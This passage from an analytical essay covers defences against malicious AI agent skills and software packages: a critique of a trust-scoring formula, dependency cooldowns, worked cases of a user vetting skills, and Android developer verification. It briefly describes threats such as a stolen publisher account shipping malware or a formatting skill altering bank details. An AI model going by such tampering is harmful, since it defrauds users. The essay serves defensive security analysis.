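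T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H.

If the skill depends on others, the tool multiplies T by the lowest score among those skills. It then multiplies the result by e^(−0.01t), where t is the number of days since the last update, so the score halves about every 69 days. A score of at least 0.25 earns level 1, at least 0.5 earns level 2, and at least 0.75 earns level 3.

Bhardwaj gives provenance and behaviour more weight because they are most directly under the control of the author and the tool. That is a weak reason, since an attacker who writes a skill controls the same evidence as an honest author. Two examples show what the weights can do:

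| Skill | P | B | C | H | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, anonymous and unsigned, and the scan finds nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2, "community verified" |
| From an established firm whose account someone has stolen, and the scan finds a critical violation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2, "community verified" |

If an empty history counts as a clean one, the first skill gets the label even though no community has verified it. The second example is more serious, because a good reputation outweighs direct evidence of danger. Bhardwaj suggests that a company might require level 2 for all skills in real use, and both skills would qualify. But the paper combines that rule with limits on permissions, which might still block the second skill.

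Bhardwaj proves that more favourable evidence never lowers the score, but this holds for any weights that aren't negative. To test how much the weights matter, Bhardwaj scored ten invented skills with 100 random sets of weights. The scores typically varied by about 13% of their average. The paper also reports a variation of 25% or more for skills with mixed evidence, which contradicts its reported range of 7–17%. The test doesn't measure whether low-scoring skills are more likely to be malicious.

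Bayes' rule suggests how to choose better weights. If the pieces of evidence are independent, each one adds its log likelihood ratio to the log odds that the skill is malicious. Someone could estimate these ratios from confirmed cases, although the estimates would become outdated as attackers adapted. Until someone does, a severe finding should block a skill whatever its score.

The formula's treatment of time is also questionable. A skill that scores 0.85 falls to 0.35 after 90 days without an update and to 0.14 after 180. The second score puts it at level 0, "unsigned", even if its signature is still valid. A simple form-filling skill may go without updates because it is finished. An update stops the decline and restarts the clock, but it is also how a thief would deliver malware.

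### Waiting for others to find the problem

With a waiting period, often called a cooldown, the user's software ignores each new version for a few days, in the hope that someone else will discover any attack in that time.

The engineer William Woodruff examined ten past attacks on software packages. In *package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) reports that eight lasted less than a week, so waiting seven days before installing new versions would have avoided them. Some were much shorter. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that npm removed them after four to five hours, but by then the attackers had stolen passwords and keys from thousands of developers.

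Ten cases are too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%, and they leave out attacks that nobody has noticed. A waiting period may also help less for skills than for packages, because removal can be slower, as it was for omnicogg on ClawHub. It also doesn't protect against an outside web page or a remote server that changes without a new version.

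Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait depend on others who don't. If everyone waited a week, the attacks that victims discover might surface a week later. Freund, for example, found the xz backdoor by running the new version. But security companies can scan a release without using it in their own products, so they would still find at least some attacks just as quickly. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting gives users time but can't create trust. Sonatype sells an alternative, but it's right that a week without complaints is weak evidence that a component is safe if hardly anyone uses it.

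Waiting periods for new releases are becoming more common. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 had adopted a waiting period, most often seven days. In July, GitHub made three days the default. Waiting seems to cause little disruption in ordinary use. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, reports that one company's seven-day rule blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. All those Jurković checked were normal releases, which the company could install a few days later.

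Waiting a week to install updates helps Dana avoid malicious ones, but it also delays urgent repairs. Suppose one update in 10,000 is malicious and waiting avoids 80% of those. With $20,000 at stake, waiting saves her an average of $1.60 per update. Suppose also that one update in 20 closes a security hole, and that an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting the old version during that week. Waiting then costs her an average of $1.00 per update. Waiting is slightly better on these invented numbers, but if attackers are already exploiting the hole, she should update at once.

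Dependabot exempts security updates from its default cooldown (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Several tools can end the wait early when someone publishes a security advisory (Nesbitt, *Package Manager Trends*, 2026). This is safer than letting publishers mark their own updates as urgent, because someone who stole a publisher's account would also need a false advisory. Fixes without an advisory still have to wait.

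Many projects already take far longer than a week to adopt a fixed release. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined projects that use Maven, a build tool for Java. Projects with evidence of Dependabot's security updates took a median of 73.2 days, while those that had set up its regular updates took 10.4 days. Waiting three more days would add about 4% to the first delay and 29% to the second.

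A setting can also fail silently. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written "default" instead of "default-days" in its settings, so its updates didn't wait at all. Nesbitt reports that an old version of pnpm, another JavaScript package tool, ignored the waiting period during an attack on Nx. The latest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting. Agent runtimes should do the same when they don't support a permission that a skill declares.

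### Three cases

Suppose Dana's agent finds a skill for formatting client letters, written by an unknown author. The skill needs access to only one document and no network, so it can start in the lowest tier after an automatic scan. A malicious version could still change the bank details in a letter. Software can check for that by comparing the text before and after formatting, since a formatting skill shouldn't change any words.

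A payment tool from a large firm has a much better-known publisher but requires more care, because it needs network access and permission to move money. Dana's employer should find it through the firm's own website, store the firm's key and have someone review the version it installs. The most useful limits are outside the tool. For example, the bank could cap payments at $500 a day and ask a person to approve each new payee. Those limits still work if someone steals the firm's publishing account, or if the tool runs on a remote server and its code changes without notice.

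For an invoice-sorting adapter from a respected laboratory, Dana's software should check the laboratory's signature, accept only the safetensors format and run the model without network access. These measures don't prevent wrong answers, which are the main risk. Her employer can test the adapter's accuracy and its resistance to hijacking, then limit which decisions depend on its answers. A person might still look at every invoice above $1,000. If the adapter marked a forged invoice "routine", checking a random 5% of the routine invoices would have only a 5% chance of catching it.

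A ranking by origin alone would put the formatting skill last. It needs the least human attention because it can do the least damage.

### Does this shut out unknown developers?

Any rule that rewards a good record favours those who already have one. A large firm's first skill benefits from the firm's name, while an unknown developer gets less access, probably attracts fewer users and so takes longer to build a record. As long as developers can freely create new names, newcomers will have to bear some burden, but whoever sets the default can choose what it is.

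Google requires Android developers to verify their identity and register their apps, including those they distribute outside its store. Otherwise, certified Android devices won't install the apps in the normal way. The rule has applied at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand since 30 September 2026, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). It will extend to every country from January 2027, starting with seven app distributors and reaching all other sources over several months.

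Google's main reason for the rule is that criminals whose apps it removes can come back under new names. When it announced the plan in August 2025, it said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the wider internet than in its own store. It compared the rule to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Google's store both reviews apps and checks identities, so the malware figure doesn't show how much the identity check contributes. It's also too early to judge the rule by its results in the first four countries.

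F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, is one of the rule's strongest critics. It builds many of its apps from public source code written by volunteers. F-Droid says it can't force those volunteers to register with Google, and that registering the apps itself would in effect mean taking control of them. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, says registration involves paying a fee, accepting Google's terms, and providing government identification, evidence of the developer's signing key and a list of all the developer's apps. It also quotes F-Droid as calling the rule an "existential threat". In September 2026 F-Droid was nevertheless preparing its biggest update in a decade (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*).

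The objection is partly about power, because Google runs the largest Android store and will now decide which developers can easily reach users through its competitors. It's also about safety, since someone who writes an app for protesters may have good reason not to give a company their identity documents. Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of installations, but the rest could come from much more than 1% of developers.

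The campaign's claim that there is no way to opt out is too strong. Experienced users will still be able to install unregistered apps after a 24-hour wait (Bonggolto, 2026, *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*). The delay presumably makes it harder for a scammer to rush a victim through the steps on the phone. Pogorelec reports that students and hobbyists can also share apps with up to 50 devices through a free account that doesn't require government identification.

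The hobbyist account is the better model for skills because it limits the damage unknown publishers can do and doesn't require them to prove who they are. A sandbox would be better still, because paperclerk could reach any number of users as long as pdf-forms needs only one file at a time. Developers whose tools need email or passwords would still be at a disadvantage, so they should be able to earn more access through an independent review of their files instead of an identity check. Few hobbyists would pay $1,000 for a review, so marketplaces would probably have to fund reviews of the most useful skills from unknown authors.
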